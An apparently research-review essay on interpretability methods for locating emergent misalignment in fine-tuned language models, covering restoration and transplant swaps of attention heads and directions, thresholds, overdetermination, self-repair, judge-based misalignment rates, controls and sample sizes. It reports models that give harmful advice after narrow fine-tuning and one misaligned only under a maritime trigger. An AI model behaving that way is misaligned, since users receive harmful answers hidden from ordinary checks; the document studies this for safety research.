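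Language models have thresholds of this kind. A model that always writes the most likely token changes its answer only when a different token becomes the most likely, and the judge's cutoff for misaligned answers is also a threshold. Random sampling smooths the threshold without removing its effect. For example, suppose the base model's log-odds of misbehavior are −6 and each of the three components adds 2. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the misbehavior occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. The misbehavior rate then rises from 0.2% to 1.8%, 12% and 50% as components are added. Restoring one component lowers the rate from 50% to 12%, which removes 77% of the acquired misbehavior, whereas transplanting one raises the rate from 0.2% to 1.8%, which produces only 3% of it.

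In most of these experiments, the fine-tuned models misbehave in well under half of their answers, and the base models almost never do. At such low rates, a push of the same size changes the rate much more in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. Purely additive components would therefore often produce a successful restoration followed by a failed transplant, so this result alone is weak evidence that the components interact.

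### A diagnostic based on the margin

One can separate the two explanations by measuring the quantity to which the threshold applies. Call this quantity the *margin*. For a choice between two tokens, it is the difference between their *logits*, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If contributions to the margin simply add, the margin of a hybrid with fine-tuned components $T$ is

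$$m(T) = m_0 + \sum_{i \in T} c_i$$

where $m_0$ is the base model's margin and $c_i$ is the contribution of component $i$. Restoring a group $S$ then changes the fine-tuned model's margin by

$$m(A \setminus S) - m(A) = -\sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

and transplanting $S$ changes the base model's margin by

$$m(S) - m(\emptyset) = +\sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Unless the group interacts with the rest of the network, the two tests change the margin by equal and opposite amounts, however large the group is. Changes of different sizes therefore mean that the group does interact with the rest of the network. If the changes are the same size but the tests still disagree about the behavior, a threshold explains the disagreement.

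Suppose a model misbehaves when its margin is above 0, and the fine-tuned model has a margin of 1 while the base model has a margin of −5. If restoring a head lowers the first margin to −1 and transplanting it raises the second to −3, the head contributes 2 in both models. But only the restoration changes the behavior, because only it moves the margin across zero. If the transplant had raised the margin only to −4.9, most of the head's effect would have depended on other changes from fine-tuning.

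In real networks, the contributions of components add up only approximately. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, and are negligible where the network is nearly affine (a linear function plus a constant) between the two. The additive formula should therefore work best when fine-tuning has changed the activations only slightly.

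One source of interaction is the normalization step between an attention head and the MLP of the same layer. It rescales the whole residual stream, so changing the head also changes what the MLP receives. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) derives a formula for this interaction and measures it in small transformers trained on an artificial task. Across 39 ways of removing components, the additive model predicted the network's behavior less well where the interaction was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). There is no established cutoff below which one can safely ignore an interaction, because the gap that seemed to separate harmless interactions from harmful ones in the first 14 cases disappeared in the other 25.

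Equal and opposite changes don't prove that contributions add, either, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. With swapped activations, two components in a row can each account for the entire change in the margin, as the flag writer and the copier did in the earlier example, even though their contributions don't add.

### Overdetermination, preemption and responsibility

Lawyers and philosophers faced these problems long before machine learning researchers did. Courts commonly use the "but for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The restoration test applies the same standard to a component. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates the "but for" test's best-known failure with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire.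 The forest would still have burned if only one of them had happened, so by the "but for" test neither caused the fire.

This is *overdetermination*, in which more than one sufficient cause is present at once. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the example of two people who each give a man a lethal dose of poison. Both doses caused his death, though neither was necessary. The paper suggests thinking of a cause as something that contributed to the outcome, and warns against treating causes as necessary and sufficient conditions.

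In *preemption*, one potential cause acts and so prevents another from acting. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) retells a standard story about a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee shoots and the victim dies. His shot caused the death, but the victim would have died without it.

The NESS test, associated with the legal scholar Richard Wright, handles both cases. It counts an event as a cause if the event is a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions that actually held. The lightning passes because it is sufficient by itself, and removing it from that set leaves no fire source. In the threshold example, every component passes at all three thresholds. The sufficient set contains all three components at a threshold of 5, two at 4, and one at 2. The result at 4 is the most useful because both swap tests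 give a single component a score of 0 there.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined *actual causation* similarly, using explicit causal models. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some permitted change to the other circumstances. For example, the fire depends on the lightning if we suppose that the arsonist did not drop the match. The definition restricts the permitted changes to handle preemption. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, we can't make Billy's throw a cause by supposing that Suzy never threw, because his rock in fact hit nothing. According to *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), a formal version of the NESS test agrees with this definition in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl originally discussed.

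A causal model gives the right answer about Suzy and Billy only if it includes what happened between the throws and the shattering. Halpern shows that if the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, both throws count as causes. Swap experiments have the same limitation, because two components that act at the same time can produce the same misbehavior rates in all four hybrids as one component with a dormant backup (the OR row of the first table). Distinguishing these cases requires looking inside the intact fine-tuned model to see whether the second component is already contributing.

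Causation in this sense is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a *degree of responsibility*, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1 for the win. If the result is 11–0, five other votes have to change before one vote matters, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. In the threshold example, a component's responsibility is 1 at a threshold of 5. It is 1/2 at a threshold of 4, because one other component must be removed first, and 1/3 at a threshold of 2, because both others must be removed.

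In swap experiments, the degree of responsibility distinguishes a redundant component from an irrelevant one, which a necessity score of 0 can't do. But it counts changes and ignores their size. Halpern calls the definition naive and gives the example of two voters who control blocks of votes that they may split. The smaller voter has responsibility 1/2 even with a single vote against the other's 1,000. Attention heads contribute very unequal amounts, so a researcher would need one of the weighted versions Halpern sketches.

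### Self-repair

Preemption also occurs in neural networks. When researchers *ablate* a component (delete its output or replace it with an uninformative value), later components often compensate for part of the effect. Researchers found "backup" heads that do this in 2022, while mapping GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. After an attention layer in the middle of the network was ablated, later attention layers contributed more, and late MLPs that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. Together these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

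One proposed explanation was *dropout*, a training technique that rewards spare capacity by randomly disabling parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a general explanation because their model was trained without it. They also asked whether the component responsible for an output is the one that normally produces it or the one that would replace it, and suggested using actual causation to answer this.

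Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text and found that self-repair was widespread but irregular. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. This amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. The final normalization step may account for about 30% of self-repair, because removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream and normalization then scales up everything that remains.

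In the latest explanation, what looks like a repair happens because other parts of the network had been opposing the removed component and now stop, rather than because a backup switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four models true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers reduced the core's signal in steps from its normal value to zero and then to its reverse, and measured how other parts of the network responded. A backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal fell below some level, but 68 of the 81 parts they tested responded along a straight line. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which push against the core in the intact model and push less as its signal weakens. The straight line holds only within the signal's normal range, and the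 team chose the 81 parts because they write words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

A counterweight can look just like a dormant backup in an ablation experiment. Suppose a core component adds 3 to the margin, and a second component adds 2 when the core is off and 0 when it is on. Ablating the core lowers the margin from 3 to 2, and ablating the second component changes nothing. Ablating both lowers the margin to 0, a drop of 3, although the separate drops add up to only 1. The second component may still respond linearly to the core, and only intermediate doses, like those Ahmad and colleagues used, can show whether it does.

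Whether the swap tests agree depends on whether the base model also contains the compensating component. If both models contain the same linear compensating component, restoring the core lowers the margin by 1 and transplanting it raises the margin by 1. The tests agree, but both underestimate the core's direct contribution of 3. If fine-tuning created the compensating component, the base model lacks it, so transplanting the core raises the margin by the full 3. Restoring the core still lowers the margin by only 1, so the core looks more sufficient than necessary.

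The opposite case may be more relevant to misbehavior. A base model could have backups for its *good* behavior that compensate when an experimenter inserts a misaligned component, and fine-tuning could have weakened those backups. Restoration would then succeed, but transplantation would fail. This remains a conjecture because all the self-repair studies above compare a model with an altered version of itself.

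### Causes that single swaps miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that redundancy biases interpretability research, because researchers who change one component at a time will systematically miss causes that have a substitute. Mueller objects to accepting these omissions for the sake of a manageable search, since some kinds of behavior may be more redundant than others, and researchers would then miss the causes of those kinds in particular. Continuous measurements don't solve the problem, because researchers usually apply a cutoff to decide which components belong in the circuit.

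His remedy is to test in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and inserting its activation where it is not. A component counts as a cause if either test changes the behavior. In a swap experiment, this means accepting components that score high on either test, which would catch both rows of the first table where the tests disagree. It would still miss $b$ and $c$ in the example where $a$ needs one of them, and every component when the threshold is 4.

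Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Backup heads are examples of preemption. When several components push toward the same output, their effects often add, so each remains detectable. Chen and colleagues later found OR gates, but these may also be preemption, because they come from the task with the well-known backup heads. It is therefore uncertain how much a restoration test misses in practice, though the threshold example shows that even additive effects can go undetected when one measures only the behavior.

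### Patching and ablation measure different things

Some experiments test sufficiency with a transplant, copying a fine-tuned component into the base model, and test necessity with an ablation, deleting that component from the fine-tuned model. The two tests can then also disagree because deleting a component is different from restoring its base version.

Khemais makes the difference exact for a model in which contributions to the margin add. Component $i$ contributes $\beta_i \alpha_i(x)$, where $\alpha_i(x)$ is its activity on input $x$ and $\beta_i$ is its fixed effect on the margin. Patching copies the activity from a donor input $x_A$ to a receiver input $x_B$, and changes the receiver's margin by

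$$\beta_i \left( \alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B) \right)$$

Ablating the component changes the margin by

$$-\beta_i \, \alpha_i(x_B)$$

Patching thus measures a contrast between two runs, while ablation measures a level in one run, and neither measurement bounds the other. Khemais proves this with a group of two or more identical components. Each has an effect $\beta_i$ of 1, an activity of 1 on the donor and an activity of −0.5 on the receiver, and the receiver's margin is −1. Patching any one component adds 1.5 and raises the margin to 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating any one adds 0.5 and raises the margin only to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. Each component is therefore sufficient under patching but not necessary under ablation, even though no other component compensates for the ablated one.

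Replacing a component with another model's version also differs from deleting it. Suppose that a head contributes 3 to the fine-tuned model's margin and 1 to the base model's. Restoring the base version in the fine-tuned model lowers the margin by 2, and transplanting the fine-tuned version into the base model raises it by 2, but ablating the head in the fine-tuned model lowers the margin by 3. If the head contributes 3 in both models, both swap tests correctly find no effect, while ablation still lowers the margin by 3. Ablation can therefore implicate a component that fine-tuning did not change. Restoration and transplant tests are the right pair for the margin diagnostic because both measure the difference between the models.

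Ahmad and colleagues conclude from their experiments that setting a neuron to zero or to its average removes a different share of its signal on each prompt, so even two ablations of the same neuron may not be comparable.

### Testing pairs and larger groups

The interaction introduced with the two scores distinguishes the three structures in the first table. For a pair, it is the effect of changing both components minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone. It is 40 points for a joint requirement, −40 for redundancy and 0 for additive contributions. When the network has other fine-tuned components, the result can depend on whether the test transplants the pair into the original model or restores it in the fine-tuned model. At a threshold of 4 in the three-component example, transplanting one component does nothing and transplanting two produces the misbehavior, which looks like a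 joint requirement. Restoring one component also does nothing and restoring two removes the misbehavior, which looks like redundancy. Each description is correct for the model in which the test was run, so a pair should be tested in both models.

Restoring a pair of components is not always enough. At a threshold of 2, the misbehavior disappears only when all three components are restored. The number of possible groups also grows quickly with group size. The 368 heads that Haseeb and Tahir ranked form 67,528 pairs and more than 8 million groups of three. Starting with the highest-ranked single components keeps the search small, but *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that this shortcut misses mechanisms whose members matter only in combination.

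When researchers already know part of the mechanism, they can find the rest with much less computation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) first ablates the known components and then measures how much more each remaining component matters than before. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, and the increase for each candidate includes all its interactions with the known group, however many components they involve. The paper also proves that no score based on single components in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

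They tried the method on the indirect-object circuit. Ablating its three main heads changes the model's preference for the correct name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. The method ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they ablated other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depended on which heads were ablated, not just on the amount of damage.

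The same procedure would work with model swaps. To find substitutes, one can restore a known group in the fine-tuned model and look for components whose restoration then has a larger effect. To find missing partners, one can transplant the group into the base model and look for components whose transplantation then has a larger effect. In the example where the misbehavior requires $a$ together with $b$ or $c$, transplanting $a$ first makes the effects of both $b$ and $c$ detectable. The procedure needs a starting group, though, and when the threshold is 4, single swaps don't identify one.

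Restoration results also set a minimum size for sufficient groups. If restoring a group of components removes the misbehavior, every sufficient group must share at least one component with it, as long as adding fine-tuned components never prevents misbehavior. At a threshold of 4, restoring any pair removes the misbehavior. A group needs at least two components to overlap with all three pairs, so no single component can be sufficient. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this kind of bound to judge automatically discovered circuits. In its experiments, which considered restoration-like groups of at most three components, no circuit was smaller than the bound and some matched it. The fastest search method stopped at larger circuits, while the slowest came closest to the smallest possible circuit.

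*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) proves that finding the smallest groups of neurons that sustain a behavior, or the neurons vital to it, is PSPACE-hard, even for simple threshold neurons with few connections. Computer scientists expect no efficient general solution to such problems. The proof relies on circuits that are themselves hard to simulate, whereas running a language model once is easy, so the result doesn't carry over directly. For language models, the obstacle is the number of groups to test.

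Even an exhaustive search may not yield a single answer. At a threshold of 4, the smallest sufficient groups are three different pairs, and each could equally be called the location of the misbehavior. Chen and colleagues saw this in practice when they repeated searches with different random seeds. Circuits found by noising alone varied more from run to run than circuits found by combining noising and denoising. With one method and circuits of 5,000 connections, two noising-only runs differed by about 510 more connections on average than two combined runs. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a successful ablation as evidence about that intervention, and ask for more evidence before anyone calls the circuit the unique location of a behavior.

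## Choosing what to swap and how to measure the result

In a swap experiment, the experimenter first chooses whether to swap weights or activations. The two methods suit different questions and also differ in practice. Swapping weights is easy if the fine-tuning used LoRA, because the experimenter just keeps LoRA's trained additions to some matrices and removes the rest. The resulting hybrid runs without a second model. Swapping activations requires running both models on the same text, but it also works for parts that have no weights of their own, such as directions in activation space.

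The next choice is how large a unit to swap. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a trade-off between how fine the units are and how many there are. The model that Haseeb and Tahir used has 36 layers, 576 attention heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons. Testing every layer takes little compute, but each layer does many things at once, so a positive result reveals little about the mechanism. Neurons are more specific, but they have too many combinations to test them all.

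The list of candidates also limits what a search can find. Haseeb and Tahir ranked heads by how far each one moved the residual stream at layer 23 (counting from 0) toward a misalignment direction, so only the 368 heads in earlier layers could qualify. Training also changed the later heads and the MLPs, but the ranking doesn't show whether those matter.

Patching small units one at a time can miss effects that several units produce together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched neighboring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL during factual recall. Patching several layers at once gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the summed effects of patching the same layers one at a time. They recommend starting with single layers and using groups only if the single-layer effects are small. A group's effect can't be attributed to any one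 layer in it.

### Directions and the subspace illusion

A direction is a more flexible unit than a head or a neuron because it can combine small contributions from many neurons. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to compute or train the one they test. One training method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), adjusts a direction until copying activations along it from one run to another produces the desired output.

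Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can succeed with a direction that the network does not normally use. Their toy network copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x) \qquad f = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal. Patching from run $A$ into run $B$ along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

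$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\, v$$

Let the input be 5 in run $A$ and 1 in run $B$, and let $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The patch changes $h_B$ from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 5, as if the network had copied run $A$'s input, even though $v$ doesn't involve the third unit. The patch takes the difference between the runs in the first unit and writes part of it into the second, which is never active in a normal run. Replacing the first two units with their full values from run $A$ would have given $(5, 0, 1)$ and left the output at 1.

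Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. A trained direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the position of a name, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They think directions in the residual stream are less prone to this effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". The test for an illusion is to remove the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and check whether the effect survives. They applied this test to the toy network's third unit, which is clearly the correct direction, and only 20% of the effect survived. The test can therefore reject a correct direction. They also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the trained MLP directions produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases.

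The latest work, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), replaces that test with a simpler comparison. It proves that, as long as a linear approximation holds, the effects of patching a state's perpendicular parts separately sum to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore raise the output more than the whole state does only if the other parts together lower it. In the toy network, patching the whole state raises the output by 4. Patching along $v$ also raises it by 4, patching the third unit raises it by another 4, and patching along the remaining direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, lowers it by 4.

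Training that always rewards a larger effect tends to select parts of the state that have more effect than the whole state. In a small Qwen model that judged movie reviews, a DAS direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing the effect of every trained direction with that of replacing the whole state at the same place.

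Patching along the direction $v$ and patching all three units both raise the output by 4, so $v$ looks normal in that comparison. But patching only the two units that $v$ involves has no effect. A direction inside an MLP should therefore be compared with a swap of that MLP's activations, not of the entire residual stream. If patching the direction transfers more misbehavior than swapping all of the MLP's activations, the excess is not evidence that the fine-tuned model uses the direction.

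### Which tokens to overwrite, and with what

An experiment can swap in the other model's activations at the prompt tokens only, or at every generated token as well. Swapping only at the prompt tests whether the misbehavior depends on how the model represents the question. The fine-tuned component is still active while the model writes its answer, so it may contribute to the misbehavior even if the swap fails to restore the original behavior. Swapping at every token replaces the fine-tuned component completely, and Haseeb and Tahir did this when they measured behavior. But they ranked the heads by swapping at prompt tokens only, so a head that matters only while the model writes its answer could have ranked low.

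The replacement can be the base model's value, zero, an average or random noise. Only base values isolate what fine-tuning changed. Noise is also unlike anything the network processed in training. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name in the Mary-and-John task give that name 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted a sentence by swapping in another name, these heads kept their usual attention pattern and followed the new sentence. When they added noise to the name instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, giving 26% to one and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads one step before these then repaired the answer much less well than it had after the name swap.

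Base values are safer, but a hybrid can still reach internal states that neither model reaches alone. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a network outside its normal range. The shift can be harmless, but it can also activate normally inactive pathways and give a misleading confirmation.

### Three ways to measure the result

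Haseeb and Tahir used three measures in one study. The first is the cosine similarity between the model's internal state at the last prompt token and a misalignment direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It requires no generated text, so it takes little enough compute to rank hundreds of heads.

The second measure is the model's preference between two fixed answers to the same prompt, one misaligned ($y^m$) and one aligned ($y^a$). For a model $M$ and a prompt $x$, it compares the average log-probability per token:

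$$q_M(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} \log P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \qquad S_M = q_M(y^m \mid x) - q_M(y^a \mid x)$$

The third measure lets the model write freely and has a judge score the answers.

These measures can disagree because each covers a different stage. A direction computed from misaligned and aligned answers may also reflect their style or subject, and changing the internal state along it may not affect later layers. Yiqi Liu, Yang Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, told models to withhold the answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple classifier could identify the correct answer from the models' internal states every time, yet the models never gave it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that abrupt changes in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently accompany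 misaligned answers.

The preference score comes closer to measuring behavior, but it compares two particular texts that the model might never write. It also scores each token as if the model had already written the ones before it, so a model that would readily continue a harmful answer may still be very unlikely to start it. A score near zero also doesn't mean that misbehavior is rare. On nine test prompts, the medical-advice model's average preference was −0.009, slightly in favor of the aligned answers, but 38.9% of its own answers were misaligned. The sports model's average preference favored the aligned answers more, at −0.022, but 41.7% of its own answers were misaligned. The medical model had written all the fixed answers, which may have affected the comparison.

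Only the third measure shows misbehavior, since misbehavior is something the model writes. A transplant that raises the cosine similarity has changed an internal state, but it may not make the base model give bad advice. The other two measures are useful for finding candidates and for measuring margins, which a rate can hide. Zhang and Nanda note that a probability already close to zero can't reveal components that push it lower. The same applies to a base model's misbehavior rate, so transplanting a component that suppresses misbehavior would appear to do nothing.

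### What else changes a misalignment rate

The judge's coherence filter affects the rate in two ways. One is the cutoff, which is as low as 30 in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). The other is the treatment of incoherent answers, which can stay in the total or drop out of it. Suppose that a swap damages a model that gives 100 answers:

| | Misaligned | Aligned | Incoherent | Rate among all answers | Rate among coherent answers |
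|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 30 | 60 | 10 | 30% | 33% |
| After the swap | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20% | 50% |

The same swap lowers one rate and raises the other. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Peiyang Liu, Xi Wang and colleagues (2026) keep incoherent answers in the total and also report results without the coherence filter. For swaps, it seems best to do both and to report the number of incoherent answers. The problem also arises without a swap. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning reduced the share of coherent answers in all eight models they tested, by as much as 26.5 percentage points. They warn that the remaining answers may be a skewed sample.

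Small details of the alignment cutoff matter just as much. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, 2026) rescored one set of answers from a model trained on legal data. The misalignment rate was 27% when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned and 42% when a score of exactly 30 also counted. The rates differed this much because judges often give round numbers. Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gave 33% under either rule. Changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate on another set of answers from 3.7% to 8.0%.

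Judges also misclassify some answers. Peiyang Liu's team compared its judge with human raters on 320 answers. The judge caught 85% of the misaligned answers and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. With such a judge, a transplant with a measured misalignment rate of 1% may have produced no misbehavior. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, read the flagged answers of models trained on ordinary data. Some came from a model that had carried a fictional style over to serious questions, and others from a model that answered in database code. Another answer wrongly said it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which Hao and Andrews attribute to a lack of knowledge.

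Text length also affects the result. Studies disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents the misbehavior, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) attributes much of this disagreement to the evaluation. Longer test prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Rao and colleagues found a similar effect of answer length in the training data. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice and then resisted further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

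A model with a low rate of misbehavior on standard questions can also still misbehave elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a version of GPT-4o trained on data that was 10% poisonous recipes behaved almost perfectly on ordinary prompts but gave misaligned answers when the prompts had a maritime setting. Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of misbehavior separately in 104 fine-tuned models, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change from the base model. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind, most often deception. A restoration could therefore lower the standard rate without reducing deception.

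### Controls

The basic control is to swap random components that match the selected ones in number and position. Haseeb and Tahir drew ten random sets for each model, with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. If the selected heads were no different from random ones, they would still have one chance in 11 of outperforming all ten sets. With 19 random sets, the chance would be one in 20. The selected heads outperformed all ten sets in each of the three models, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

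For a direction, the corresponding control is another vector of the same length. A random vector is a weak control because it hardly affects anything the network uses. In 2,000 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 0.02. A stricter control is the real vector rotated within the space that normal activations occupy, or the difference between activations on two unrelated topics.

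A benign fine-tune shows what training does regardless of the data's content. Domingues and colleagues trained a control for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, with the same prompts, settings and random seed but good answers. The controls barely changed. But benign data is not always harmless. Gupta and colleagues trained a model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Researchers should also run the swap on the benign model. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the same five heads in a model trained on good medical advice, its preference score rose only from −0.151 to −0.147.

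A capability check guards against mistaking damage for a change in behavior. Domingues and colleagues test knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and flag any model that loses more than five percentage points while becoming more misaligned. The model with the highest misalignment had lost 6.7 points, so some of its bad answers may be due to lost ability. The hybrid in a swap experiment also needs this check, because a damaged model may stop giving harmful advice only because it can no longer give useful advice. Haseeb and Tahir's check used 30 mathematics questions, each worth 3.3 points, so it can detect only large losses.

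When a transplant fails, these controls cannot distinguish an insufficient component from a method that cannot install any behavior at all. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs a comparison behavior that the same kind of swap can switch both on and off. Yiqi Liu and colleagues used this control in a study of refusal. They gave one model the same two-option question twice, once with an instruction to answer and once with an instruction to refuse, and copied activations between the two runs. Copying the last token's state from the answering run into the refusing run made the model answer, but the reverse copy did not make it refuse. When they replaced the instruction to refuse with one to give the wrong option, the same one-token copy worked perfectly in both directions in Qwen2.5-7B.

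The method can therefore install an instructed behavior, so the asymmetry is probably due to something about refusal. The two behaviors aren't perfectly matched, because a wrong option is a single letter and a refusal is a whole sentence. Copying three token positions instead of one did produce refusals in 84% of cases. A suitable comparison for acquired misbehavior would be a harmless habit of similar length and complexity, trained into the same base model with the same settings.

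### How many answers are enough

Suppose that a fine-tuned model gives 2 misaligned answers in 15, and 1 in 15 after a restoration. If the base model never misbehaves, the necessity score is 0.5, which sounds like a substantial result. But suppose the swap did nothing, so that the three bad answers fell at random among the 30. The restored model would then get at most one of them half of the time. Even if all three had come before the swap, the result would have been unconvincing, because the probability of that by chance is

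$$\binom{15}{3} \Big/ \binom{30}{3} = \frac{455}{4060} \approx 0.11$$

The 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts) run from 4% to 38% for 2 misaligned answers in 15, and from 1% to 30% for 1 in 15. Detecting a real drop from 13.3% to 6.7% with 80% probability would take about 320 independent answers from each model. Failed transplants need large samples too. If none of 15 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as 20%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 380 answers with none misaligned.

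Answers to the same prompt are not independent, since some prompts elicit misbehavior more often than others. If the $m$ answers to each prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by $1 + (m - 1)\rho$. With 16 answers to each of nine prompts and a correlation of 0.2, the 144 answers carry as much information as 36 independent ones. Haseeb and Tahir account for this by resampling whole prompts when they compute their intervals. Such intervals still don't include variation between training runs. Domingues and colleagues, who trained each model once per dataset, note that their intervals don't show how much the results would vary with another training seed.

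## Swapping attention heads and directions

Restoring attention heads in a fine-tuned model to their base-model versions has removed much of the acquired misbehavior. Researchers have rarely run the matching transplant, which puts the fine-tuned heads into the base model. They have more often tested sufficiency by adding a direction to the base model, which is a different intervention on a different part of the network. So if restoring the heads removes the misbehavior but adding a direction fails to produce it, the two results do not yet conflict.

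### Five heads in three fine-tuned models

In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir chose the five heads for each of their three fine-tuned models by transplanting one head at a time into the base model and measuring the shift toward the misalignment direction. Two heads in layer 21 and one in layer 18 ranked among the top five in all three models, and any two models shared seven of their top ten heads. Two sets of ten heads drawn at random from 368 would share 0.27 heads on average.

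They then ran the restoration test on written answers, but for the transplant of all five heads they measured only the effect on the internal state. The last two rows of the table show that effect as a fraction of the full difference between the base and fine-tuned models.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment rate, fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| After restoring the five selected heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
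| After restoring random heads (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Internal gap closed by transplanting the five heads | 22% | 48% | 52% |
| Internal gap closed by transplanting one random set | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Assuming the base model never misbehaves, the necessity scores are 0.41, 0.75 and 0.73. The answers also became more coherent in all three models, so incoherent output doesn't explain the drop. The medical result is the weakest. Restoring random heads removed 5.4 of the 16 points, and the 95% interval for the remaining difference runs from 1.7 to 20.2 points. The other two intervals have lower bounds of 31.9 and 19.7 points.

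The transplant results show that the five heads carry a substantial part of the internal change, especially in the financial and sports models. Haseeb and Tahir had selected the heads by the same measure, on other prompts, which makes this result less surprising. They didn't have the base model write answers with the transplanted heads, so they didn't test whether the heads are sufficient to cause the misbehavior. They also caution that the restoration results don't show that the five heads are a complete or minimal mechanism.

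The missing test, transplanting the heads into the base model, might produce almost no misbehavior even if the heads contribute just as much there. Restoring the heads in the financial model lowered the log-odds of a misaligned answer by about 2. If the base model gives one misaligned answer in 1,000 and transplanting the heads raises its log-odds by the same amount, its rate would rise to about 0.7%, or one misaligned answer in 144, the number of answers Haseeb and Tahir collected per condition. Distinguishing 0.7% from 0.1% would take well over a thousand answers. The preference score for fixed answers would be more practical, because it could show whether the heads move the base model's margin as much as they move the fine-tuned model's.

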